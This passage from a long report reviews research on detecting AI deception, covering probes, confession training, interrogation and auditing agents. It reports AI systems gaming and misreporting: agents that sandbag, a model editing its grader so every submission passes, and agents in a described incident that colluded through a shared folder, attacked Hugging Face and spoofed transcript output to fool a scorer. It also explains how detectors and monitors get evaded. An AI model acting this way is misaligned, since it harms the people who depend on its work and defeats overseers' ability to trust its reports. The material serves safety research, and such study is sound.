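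The researchers tested the probes on agents that were doing an ordinary computer task while secretly pursuing another. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, slightly better than the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions (0.977 and 0.976). The advantage was larger at a strict threshold. With a false alarm rate of 1% on the largest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a capable model that costs far more to run. The probes' performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

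They then tried the probes on one organism of their own and seven of those that Cooney and colleagues had made. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two models with a hidden belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the model that underperformed at maths. The median, about 0.91, is well above the older probes' 0.75 on trained lies.

Broader data probably explains part of the better result, but the comparison is not exact. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged and honest denials that it had not, which removed doubtful cases. A much simpler measure, how strongly the model leaned towards admitting dishonesty when asked, also had a median of about 0.91. Hopkins and colleagues found that mixing more kinds of lie into the training data did not help their detectors, but they had far fewer kinds and used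 a different type of detector, so both results could be right.

The maths result is hard to interpret. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had the hidden goal when they asked about it. As evidence, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour, and they cite other findings, including some from a separate tool for interpreting internal activity. But if any failed detection can be explained by a missing belief, the claim that the probe works is difficult to refute. Levine made the same complaint about theories of human deception cues whose defenders blame every failure on low stakes.

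The training transcripts were also largely artificial, and the researchers warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed up with *SynthDeception*, a collection of more realistic scenarios in which agents work in several fields. It tests the earlier probes and new ones trained on the collection. These scenarios are also AI-generated, so they can show whether a probe works in a new setting but not how well it would detect deception that arises on its own in real work.

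### What researchers can do with a model but not a person

Research on AI lie detectors has gone much the same way as research on human cues to lying. Early results looked excellent, but the detectors did worse on new material than on the examples used to build them. However, several obstacles to research on people are much smaller with AI.

Researchers can run a model on the same question many times, changing one detail and keeping everything else fixed, but they can't repeat an interview with a person this way. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran some prompts up to 16 times to get an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. Von Klinski and colleagues put an honest and a dishonest answer after an identical prompt. Such controls can reveal that a detector relies on the wrong feature before anyone uses the detector.

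Labelled examples are also easy to produce with AI. Hartwig and Bond's analysis of combined human cues covered 26,866 messages, from 144 samples collected over decades. A single AI project can produce several times as many. AI researchers also now routinely test a detector on lies it was not trained on, which Levine complains that researchers on human cues seldom do.

Differences between individuals also matter less with AI models than with people. An interviewer rarely has a set of known lies from the same person to compare against, but Cooney and colleagues could train a separate detector for each model, using only examples from that model.

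The biggest difference from reading a person is that we can read an AI's internal activity, but the value of doing so is still uncertain. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* found that detectors gained very little from the original activity that they couldn't recover from altered transcripts. The hidden-goal denials are better evidence that internal activity can add something, because the visible text in those cases gave no clue.

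The lies that matter most would come from highly capable models hiding dangerous goals of their own, but Cooney and colleagues point out that researchers have no models known to be doing this. Researchers therefore have to hope that a detector developed on artificial secrets will work on real ones, much as psychologists have hoped that students lying about a film resemble suspects lying about a murder.

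### Is there a stable belief to detect?

A human liar normally knows the truth while stating the falsehood. This may not hold for a model, because a prompt can make it speak as someone else. A model playing a public relations officer might represent the company's story as false and repeat it anyway, or it might treat the story as true while it plays the part. In the second case, a detector has no lie to find, even if the model had just answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

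Some evidence suggests that a model's internal signs of truth shift with the role it plays. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them* (Ghosh, 2026), models from four families played a European scholar living in 1500. The readings of probes trained to recognise truth shifted to match the role, and the models said that 41–89% of the falsehoods people believed in 1500 were true, compared with 3–6% normally.

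This may not be a change of belief, though it looks like one. When Ghosh removed the activity that the probes were reading, the character's effect on the answers shrank by no more than 13%. So that activity changed along with the answers but did little to produce them. A detector that relied on it might work well until a change in the model or the prompt ended that correlation.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free users it behaved normally. When the prompt described a business customer, the probe separated false denials from honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.997). When the prompt described a free user, the model gave the same false denial, but the probe caught only 2% of these denials at a false alarm rate of 2%. An auditor who tested the model only as a free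 user would have found nothing wrong. The researchers suggest that the model might not "believe" it has the goal when it is in its free-user role.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by choosing whether the assistant's beliefs or the character's count as the model's own. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, whatever character it is playing. They reason that a false answer can harm users regardless of why the model gave it. That is sensible for a safety filter, though it counts false statements made in character as lies, which we would not do with a human actor.

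A model may also be unable to report why it did something. In one setting from Hopkins and colleagues, examples in the prompt marked correct answers with a star. The model then chose a wrong answer that had a star and gave a plausible explanation based on the subject. The researchers labelled such explanations as lies, but they acknowledge that the part of the process that wrote them may have had no access to the real cause. If so, the model made up a reason but was not hiding the real one. People do this too when they explain their own choices.

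Model organisms were supposed to settle such questions because their makers know what they trained the models to hide. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One earlier model, trained to believe that its user was female, still assumed a male user in 23% of new situations. The researchers' own gender models applied the intended belief in 60% or 78% of new situations, depending on the version, and their maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. These results are better, but they also come from reading what the models write.

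Proving that a model secretly believes something is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build tests from lies that they can already detect in some other way. Better experiments can reduce this circularity but probably not remove it. Smith and colleagues note that many of these difficulties apply to any method of detecting deception, including asking the model follow-up questions. Cooney and colleagues think detectors may help for now as one of several tools in an audit, but they don't think any current detector could support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has this goal".

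### Training a model with a lie detector

A developer with a working lie detector may want to use it to make the next model more honest, but training could reward the model for deceiving in ways the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which happens, using about 65,000 pairs of honest and deceptive answers. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened recently.

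They assumed a company had cheap reviewers, who preferred a convincing lie to an awkward truth, and expensive reviewers, who could tell the difference. A probe sent suspicious answers to the expensive reviewers. An honest answer earned 1 point, a lie the probe caught earned −1, and a lie it missed earned 2.

If the probe catches a share p of lies, an average lie earns:

2 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 2 − 3p

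Honesty earns more points than lying once p exceeds one third, but only for a model that lies at random. A model that learns to tell only the lies the probe misses can earn 2 points every time, however good the probe is on average.

The results depended on how freely the models could search for lies the probe would miss. Some models that generated their own answers during training and learned from the scores came to deceive in more than 85% of their responses while escaping the probe. The same method produced honest models if the probe caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept the model close to an honest starting version. When models instead learned from a fixed set of answers, which left little room to explore, fewer than 25% of responses were deceptive at realistic levels of detection.

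*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to models with up to 405 billion parameters. With a probe set to catch 99% of lies in the original data, undetected deception fell from 34% of responses in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend is good, but 14% is still high for a probe that missed only 1% of lies before the model was trained, so such a score is a poor guide to how much deception will get past a detector afterwards. When the probe's training examples came from a different kind of conversation, false alarms rose to impractical levels.

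Human suspects rarely get as much feedback as a model in training. The model receives a score after each of thousands of attempts, while someone who lies to the police may never find out which sentence gave them away.

The same pressure can affect a chain of thought. Cundy and Gleave describe earlier work in which Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised a model when its reasoning showed a plan to exploit its scoring. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Reasoning that shows no such plan after this training is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has stopped. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that developers have also created this pressure by accident numerous times while training leading models.

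*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

A developer who trains a model with a detector therefore needs a separate way to check whether the model became honest. Each of Cundy and Gleave's prompts contained the facts that a lie would contradict, so they could compare the answers with those facts and count the lies, including any the probe missed.

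## Can an AI be usefully interrogated?

Questioning an AI system can bring out things it conceals, but its denials and admissions are weak evidence on their own. GPT-4.1 revealed nothing about its hidden objectives until researchers trained it to admit simple factual errors, after which it disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details. But Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, falsely confessed to hidden behaviours in up to 20% of its answers. Questioners can do things to a model that detectives can't do to a suspect, such as training it to admit errors, but researchers have barely tested the best human interview methods on models that lie.

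### What the questioner gains and loses

A detective can surprise a suspect with a question only once, but an auditor can restart a model and ask again as often as they like, because a fresh copy has no record of the earlier questions. The auditor can also change one word and keep everything else the same. When Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B a series of yes-or-no questions, it answered that it had a "hidden objective" but not a "secret objective", though nobody had given it either. An auditor who asked only about a hidden objective might have mistaken the answer for a confession.

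Memory is a bigger problem with models than with people. A suspect usually remembers the day of the crime, at least roughly, but a model keeps nothing from an earlier session unless someone saves the transcript or gives it notes. Without them, it can only guess when asked about last Tuesday's work. If it has the transcript, it can read what it did but may still invent the reason, as with the starred answers described earlier.

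### Police methods turned into prompts

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) adapts human interview methods to find out whether a model learned about a particular person or organisation during training, which matters for privacy and copyright. Each prompt gave a name, usually with some related names as clues, and asked who the person was. This left a gap for the model to fill, an idea from the Scharff technique, in which an interviewer appears to know most of the story already.

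| Human method | What the interviewer does | What Zhu and Yang did |
|---|---|---|
| PEACE, a British interview framework | Interviews witnesses separately | Asked the same question at different randomness settings |
| Cognitive interview | Asks for events in a different order | Shuffled the clues |
| Cognitive interview | Asks for another perspective | Gave a different selection of clues each time |
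| Strategic Use of Evidence | Reveals evidence late or gradually | Gave the name alone, then added one clue per prompt |
| Reid technique | May present false evidence | Replaced one clue with an unrelated name |

A model that has learned about someone should repeat the same facts each time it is asked, whereas a model that hasn't should make up different ones. Zhu and Yang therefore measured how similar the answers were and trained a classifier on the results. They tested it on real people from Wikipedia pages in the model's training data and on invented people, whose names combined halves of two real names. Shuffling the clues worked best, with a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 75.5% for the best existing method they adapted. All the methods did worse on organisations.

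The 93% may be an overestimate. The clues about each real person came from one page, while those about each invented person came from many unrelated pages. A model might give more consistent answers about the real people partly because their clues fit together.

The experiment doesn't test lying, since the model had no reason to hide what it knew. It is closer to the concealed information test, which looks for knowledge rather than deceit. Zhu and Yang used separate prompts because one early mistake could throw off the rest of a conversation. That was sensible for their purpose, but it meant the model was never committed to an account that later evidence could contradict. Strategic Use of Evidence relies on such contradictions to expose liars.

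*PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that interviews chatbots in conversation. The chatbots play ordinary people, such as a retired school librarian, in simulations that would otherwise need human volunteers. The system asks ten basic questions on topics such as age and work, then 40 follow-ups that build on earlier answers. It searches the web for the places and institutions the chatbot mentions, and ends by repeating the first ten questions. The researchers tested eight groups of ten personas and gave 63 real people the same interview.

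The real people scored higher than every group of personas on an overall measure that combined self-consistency, agreement with the web and stable answers to repeated questions. But five of the eight groups of personas contradicted themselves less often than the real people did (in 2–4% of answers, compared with about 6%), so someone who counted only contradictions would have mistaken the real people for the fakes in those comparisons. These groups still scored lower on self-consistency because they dodged questions or gave irrelevant answers.

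Answers also changed between fresh copies. When Kim and colleagues repeated the basic questions in a new session, an average of 31% to 92% of answers matched, depending on the group. Two copies that disagree may both be making up answers, so disagreement is weak evidence of a lie. This study doesn't test lying either, because a persona has no real identity behind it to conceal.

### Training models to confess

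Asking more questions did not help the players in the festival detective game, and so far changing the model has worked better than changing the questions. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025, *Spilling the Beans*) wrote 385 school-level questions and trained GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. In one, the model answered correctly and confirmed that the answer was true. In the other, it answered wrongly and admitted this when asked. None of the examples mentioned hidden objectives.

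They then gave the model four long tasks, each with an open objective and a secret one. In one task, it had to book flights for visitors and always choose American Airlines, however expensive. In another, it had to tutor someone while getting them to reveal their email address. They instructed it to keep the secret objective confidential. Afterwards, they asked it whether it had a secret objective and, if so, what it was.

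Before the training, the model always denied having a secret objective and disclosed none of the details. Afterwards it almost always admitted having one and disclosed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. When it had no secret objective, it claimed to have one at most 1% of the time. A detail counted as disclosed only if it came up in at least five of ten repeated interrogations, a safeguard that would be impossible with a human suspect.

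Li and colleagues did best when they opened with a multiple-choice question and then moved to freer ones, because the model tended to build on its first admission. Opening with "What is your secret objective?" led to more denials. People who interview humans are usually advised to use the reverse order, beginning with an open account. Questions about whether the model had done harm also worked less well, partly because some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful. The follow-up question in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids this problem by asking only about inaccurate or biased statements and telling the model to ignore whether they were harmful.

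The training worked only if the model learned to make the mistakes as well as admit them. A version trained only to admit errors that the researchers had placed in the conversation revealed no details of its hidden objectives. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong, so that it was trained to "admit" errors it did not believe it had made.

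These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the hidden objectives were written in the model's instructions, so it could read what to confess, whereas a model may be unable to describe a goal it acquired in training. Second, confessing meant disobeying an instruction, and the training made the model less obedient in general. When a user's request conflicted with its system instructions, it followed the system instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the apparent honesty may therefore be disobedience, though Li and colleagues doubt this is the main cause.

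OpenAI is training models to confess during ordinary training. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that the model writes after its answer, listing what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. A judge model rewards the report only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut doesn't reduce any reward the model earned by taking it.

Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, honesty still earns the model more reward as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. It should, because the model can point to what it did wrong. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without making the lengths match, then reported that it had not complied. During this experiment, the judge became worse at spotting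 such failures in the answers, while the confessions approached 100% accuracy with the same judge.

Across a range of other tests, training made models more likely to admit misbehaviour. Models that hadn't misbehaved mostly reported this accurately even before the training. Results were worse on one test, where a model had a reason to underperform because a score above 50% would stop its deployment. It often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain its motive, which an overseer would most want to know. Models were also less likely to confess when they had misunderstood the task, so a clean report doesn't rule out honest mistakes.

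Neither kind of training stops models from misbehaving. GPT-4.1 pursued its hidden objectives as successfully after learning to confess as before, and Barak and colleagues describe confessions as a way to report misalignment rather than prevent it.

### Secrets instilled by training

A harder case is a model trained into a behaviour and into denying it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known habit, and trained one small add-on that gets any of them to describe its own habit. They then attached the add-on to 56 models from an earlier project that had learned to deny their hidden behaviours. Of these, 50 described their behaviour correctly at least once. An AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the add-on and 53% with the next-best tool, though the investigator had ten guesses per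 model.

The add-on was less effective at revealing the aim behind a set of behaviours. One model had learned to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. It reported 16 of its 52 known habits with the add-on and only two without it, but even with the add-on it never reported that it was trying to raise its score.

An interrogator can also write the beginning of a model's answer, which is impossible with a person. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as a particular word or the user's gender, while denying knowledge of it. They then tested whether an AI auditor could guess the secret from the results of various techniques. The two most effective techniques were starting the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and letting it continue, and having the model write the user's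 next line instead of its own. Both worked better than reading the models' internal activity. Having the model write the user's line may work because the models had learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant.

Giving an AI a half-written confession to finish is about as leading as a question can be, and it can elicit a prepared cover story as easily as the truth. When Li and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, it disclosed all the details of its hidden objectives, compared with up to 40% without the half-written confession. But when the instructions also supplied an innocent cover story, Claude mentioned that story in at least 97% of interrogations, and its disclosure of the real details fell by 40–48% on three of the four tasks.

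An easier option is to tell a model to be honest, but its answer may then show only that it follows instructions. To make training examples for their Did-You-Lie probe, Cooney and colleagues instructed models to lie and then either confess or deny having lied.

### Asking about "the AI in this transcript"

Hopkins and colleagues found that models recognise lies better when asked whether the AI in a transcript lied than when asked "Did you lie?" They suggest several reasons. A model that has just lied sometimes stands by the lie, and one that is playing a role may avoid breaking character. A model asked about another AI has no position to defend and only has to read the transcript, whereas a question about its own honesty may require it to observe processes it has no access to.

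The wording probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the answer formats also differed. The basic version of the question about another AI let the model explain its answer and give a score from 1 to 100, while the basic "Did you lie?" version allowed only a single letter.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the safety or correctness of actions, such as code changes, and varied where the same material appeared. In one test, a model rating its own code in a fresh conversation separated working from faulty code almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). The figure fell to 0.92 when the code was in the model's own earlier turn, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in the same reply. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, so the drop came from where the code appeared.

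The effect can be large. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code written under the influence of a malicious instruction hidden in the files. More reasoning did not consistently help. The models rated risk and correctness, not honesty, so the results are only indirect evidence about lying. Still, copying the transcript into a new conversation takes very little effort and removes most of the bias.

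The reason to question a model in the original conversation is that it may still have access to the computations behind its answer, including any it never wrote down. Barak and colleagues designed their confessions to use this access, though they don't yet know how much it helps. When Li and colleagues questioned their confession-trained model about work that the original GPT-4.1 had done, it detected hidden objectives slightly less well and lost its resistance to cover stories, which hints that access helps. An auditor can ask both inside and outside the original conversation and investigate if the answers differ.

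### False admissions and false denials

Innocent people sometimes confess under pressure, and models can admit even without pressure to things they haven't done. The rate of these false admissions varies a great deal between models.

| Model | What it falsely admitted to | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Four hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations | 17.5–20% |
| Two Qwen models | The same four behaviours | 0–2.5% |
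| GPT-4.1 after training to admit errors | A secret objective | 0–1% |
| Models with the introspection add-on | Deliberate underperformance | 15.8% |

Suppose an auditor questions 1,000 models, of which ten have a hidden behaviour, and all ten admit it. If 20% of the other 990 falsely admit it, the auditor gets 198 false admissions, and fewer than 5% of admissions are true. At a false admission rate of 2.5%, about 29% are true, and at 1%, about half. Real results would be worse, because many models with the behaviour would deny it.

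Cooney and colleagues also questioned the model that had learned to exploit its scoring system. The honest answer to 11 of the questions was incriminating, and the model answered eight of these with a denial. It answered the other three truthfully, but the ordinary Llama model, which had no hidden objective, gave the same answer to two of those. The first model also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world, which nobody had given it. Another model, trained to do badly on a maths test, correctly admitted this but also said it had been trained to attack humanity. Seven of its ten incriminating answers were false.

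Stronger models aren't necessarily more likely to admit what they have done. Li and colleagues cite earlier tests in which OpenAI's o1 mostly denied harmful actions it had taken, such as disabling its own oversight.

None of these studies measured how often an innocent model gives in to repeated accusations. But Hopkins and colleagues found that a significant minority of answers switched to a user's mistaken view, against the model's own stated belief. An interrogator who keeps asking "Are you sure?" may therefore get a confession without learning whether the model is guilty.

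Repeating a question in fresh sessions removes random errors, but not a consistent tendency to say yes. Control questions are more useful. An auditor can ask about misbehaviour that the model certainly hasn't learned, or put the same questions to a version without the suspect training. The model that said it had been trained to attack humanity would have failed the first check, and the scoring model's admission of a "hidden objective" would have failed the second. An admission is more convincing if it includes a detail that the auditor hadn't mentioned and can independently confirm.

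Even a true admission of a hidden objective may not show that the model carried it out. GPT-4.1 completed its hidden objectives in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, but it admitted having them whether or not it had succeeded, so an investigator would still need to find out what it had done.

### Models that recognise a test

Someone questioned by police knows that the interview is real, but a model may suspect that it is being tested. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model could tell obvious lies when it recognises a lie detection test and save subtler ones for real use. The detection method would then seem more reliable in tests than it is. They know of no study that has examined this directly in lie detection.

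Restarting the model doesn't solve the problem, because every copy may notice the same signs that it is being tested. The confession experiments contain many such signs. An instruction to pursue a secret objective and tell nobody, for example, looks a lot like a test. Changing these details one at a time could show whether the model's answers depend on them, although the model might recognise the new version as a test too.

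Cooney and colleagues think the problem of a test model holding back may be easier to handle in lie detection than elsewhere. Researchers can check whether a lie got past a detector, so they could train the model directly to evade it, which would leave less room for holding back. But this training might also weaken the evidence about what the model believes, and without that evidence researchers couldn't be sure that its statements were lies.

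### Which human techniques still apply

Few of the techniques used on humans apply to AI without changes, and most of the conclusions below are inferences rather than results from models known to be lying.

| Human technique | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Holding evidence back | Changed | The questioner can restart the model after a slip, but a model with its transcript in view already knows much of what the records contain |
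| Separate interviews | Changed | Fresh copies can't confer, but they share the same training and may tell the same false story |
| Repeating a question | Changed | Copies that disagree may be improvising, and copies that agree may share an error |
| Beginning with an open account | Changed | Li and colleagues got more from multiple-choice questions first |
| Adding mental effort | Probably lost | Models don't tire, and a fluent invented story costs them little |
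| Counting checkable details | Lost | A model can produce any number of them |
| Checking those details | Carried over | A false detail conflicts with the facts whoever supplied it |
| Testing for hidden knowledge | Carried over | Steady or revealing answers can expose what a model knows, though knowing something isn't lying |
| Pressing for a confession | Lost | Some models make false admissions even without pressure |

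It is unclear whether unexpected questions would help expose a lying AI. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes to read a model's internal activity using 13 kinds of follow-up question, including questions about sources, specific details and what else would be true if a statement were, sometimes with one to three unrelated questions in between. They did not compare how well each kind of question exposed a lie. A model also has no need to rehearse, so a question that would catch a person unprepared may not be harder for it to answer.

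Holding evidence back until after the agent answers is the technique most worth testing, given its results with people. Researchers could let an agent finish a task, then ask for its account in stages, showing it the logs either before or after it answers. If the technique worked as it does with human suspects, dishonest agents would contradict the logs more often when they saw them afterward, but honest agents would not.

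## Can an AI's account be checked against records and against other AIs?

Reviewers can check much of what an AI agent says about its work, because computers log commands and someone can often rerun the work. These checks are the nearest equivalent to the evidence-based interviews that worked well on human suspects. But they depend on records the agent can't change, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents learned to falsify parts of theirs. Having a second AI check the account also helps less than one might expect, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes.

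### An agent reports that all the tests passed

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its payment software, which has 212 automated tests. The agent reports that it has fixed the fault and that all 212 tests pass. (The example is invented.) A reviewer could check the report in five steps:

1. Before the agent starts, she arranges for a separate machine to log its commands, and stores a copy of the original tests where the agent can't reach them.
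2. When the agent finishes, she gets its full account before mentioning any records. Which tests did it run, and when? Did any fail along the way? Did it change any of them?
3. She compares the account with the log. A test run counts only if it came after the agent's last change to the code.
4. She copies the finished code to a clean machine and runs the stored tests there.
5. She runs a few new tests that the agent has never seen.

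Getting the account before revealing the evidence comes from Strategic Use of Evidence, but it probably matters less with an agent that can see its own transcript.

| What the reviewer finds | What it probably means |
|---|---|
| The log contains no test run | The report is false, though the agent may have confused a plan with something it did |
| The log shows three failures after the last change | The agent reported a pass with the failures in front of it, which is strong evidence of a lie |
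| The log shows 212 passes, but some stored tests fail on the clean machine | The agent may have changed the tests or the log, or the two machines may differ |
| The stored tests pass, but the new ones fail | The report is true, but the code may do only what the visible tests demand |
| Everything passes | The report is right about the tests, though the agent may have left out something else it did |

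The agent must have no access to the log or the stored tests, and it must not be able to predict the new tests. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. OpenAI's o3 model was supposed to build a system that solved a programming contest problem. It found that it shared a code library with the grader, and it edited the scoring function so that every submission would pass. A reviewer who reran the grader with that library would have seen the same perfect score.

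Asking the agent for more detail helps only if someone checks the detail. An agent can write "212 tests passed in 48.3 seconds" as easily whether or not it ran the tests, and the invented sentence would score as highly as a true one under the verifiability approach. The exact figures are useful because a reviewer can look for them in the log.

### Witnesses who were supposed to be separate

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to keep agents apart and their records intact. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,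 report what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, agreed a list of seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all fetched software from the same internal store. One agent found it could create folders there whose names the others would see. It had concluded that its task was impossible, as were perhaps 30–40% of the benchmark's targets, and it used a folder name to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. About 1,200 eventually exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

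In this case, the agents ran in separate containers, much like suspects interviewed in separate rooms, but they could communicate through a shared folder. Agents with identical tasks found each other and formed teams. One agent whose budget was running low sent its notes to a successor with a larger budget. Agreement among several agents' accounts is therefore weak confirmation unless someone has established that the agents couldn't communicate.

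Closing one channel may not stop agents from communicating. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board, but agents were communicating through the new copy two days later. Some also passed files through outside services.

The agents also shared what they learned about the scoring. An agent normally can't see how its work is scored, because it stops running when it submits. Some agents left scripts that would message the board when the scoring process opened their files, and one script revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A check that works on the first few agents could therefore become known to the rest.

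OpenAI also could not rely on one agent to report another. One agent refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a human, and none of those agents alerted one.

### Records the agents tried to change

The agents had worked out how to calculate their flags without breaking into anything. They believed that a model would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags, so they wanted the transcripts to show break-ins that never happened. (They were wrong: OpenAI ran no such check.)

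By 9 July the agents could add false text to the front of a command's output. By 11 July they could hide the real output, and then make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows an immediate reply of "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found false output in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of it came from small, obvious tests, though subtler changes would have been harder to find.

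The transcripts still recorded the commands that agents used to set up the trick, and no agent seems to have removed anything from its transcript afterwards. Many edited the log files inside their own containers, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately. The agents also did not tamper with their written reasoning, where they often described exactly what they were doing.

Storing a log where an agent can't change it therefore protects the log from later edits, but not from false output that the agent's machine sends to it, so the reviewer of the payment software needs the rerun as well as the log.

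The agents mostly reasoned about fooling an automated scorer and rarely about fooling people. That is mildly reassuring about their aims, but a false record can mislead anyone who reads it.

The investigators compared two separate records, the transcripts and the contents of the message board. They had an AI search the transcripts for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly chosen messages. In the final set of transcripts, it found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. The same method had earlier shown that a first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete. When OpenAI repeated the analysis, it estimated that this set covered only about 30% of the agents' activity, and it then supplied a much fuller one. Reading the first set more carefully would probably not have revealed how much was missing.

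Even the board may not be fully reliable. OpenAI reported that agents had administrator access to the system that held it by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board's contents. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered it in any important way, but can't rule it out.

### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 worth of computing for the task. Roughly 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model.

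GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes that took a while to notice. It left a large amount of data out of one draft figure and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A first search for deception missed the false command output altogether, and a later search designed to find it missed some cases.

GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the code look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had that much time.

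Hall and Thompson measured how reliable such auditors are by testing models including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled. With the threshold set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, where an agent cheats on its scoring, and about 80% of sandbagging, where it hides what it can do.

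Catching 80% at a 5% false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 2.5, compared with 0.20 for people judging strangers. The auditors had a much easier job, since a transcript usually includes the misbehaviour itself. Most of the sandbagging was also artificial, because researchers had told a model to underperform and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. The labels came from people, so the test can't measure how well an auditor finds misbehaviour that people missed. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to audit when given METR's original prompt.

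In a queue of 10,000 outputs, 100 of them deceptive, an auditor with these rates would raise 80 correct flags and 495 false ones. About 14% of its flags would be right, compared with 1.2% for a human reviewer of average skill. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors aren't yet suitable where missing a single case would be serious, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

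The second conclusion needs a qualification. If p is the true share of bad transcripts, the auditor will flag:

share flagged = 0.80 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

A team that sees 5.75% of transcripts flagged can calculate that p is 1%. But suppose the actual false alarm rate on its own agents is 5.5%. The auditor would then flag about 6.2%, and the team would estimate p at 1.7%, which is two-thirds too high. The method should work well when misbehaviour is common, but when it is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate causes a large error in the estimate.

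### An AI judge without evidence

AI does much worse when it has to judge from what a person says whether they are lying. In 2025 experiments by Markowitz and Levine, a Google model mostly believed people talking about their friends and mostly disbelieved people who denied cheating, which suggests that a machine may not be impartial. In one experiment, the model judged 85.8% of lies correctly but only 19.5% of truths, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*.

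Those rates give a d′ of 0.21, almost exactly the human average. The model's criterion was −0.97, compared with +0.18 for people, so it was far more likely than people to label a statement a lie. The 85.8% figure alone could mislead an employer deciding whether to buy the model.

That model is now old, but newer ones have done little better. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) gave 700 written statements to four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some runs the models could consult research papers on one of seven theories of deception. Accuracy was 54.5% with the papers and 54.6% without.

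The choice of theory did change the verdicts. Models that consulted papers on the verifiability approach judged 32.2% of statements true, while those that consulted papers on truth-default theory judged 88.1% true. Background reading can therefore make an AI more suspicious or more trusting without making it better at recognising lies. A company that writes a long policy on dishonesty into its monitor's instructions could shift the monitor's verdicts in the same way, and would need to test the monitor on cases where the truth is known to find out.

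### What a second checker adds

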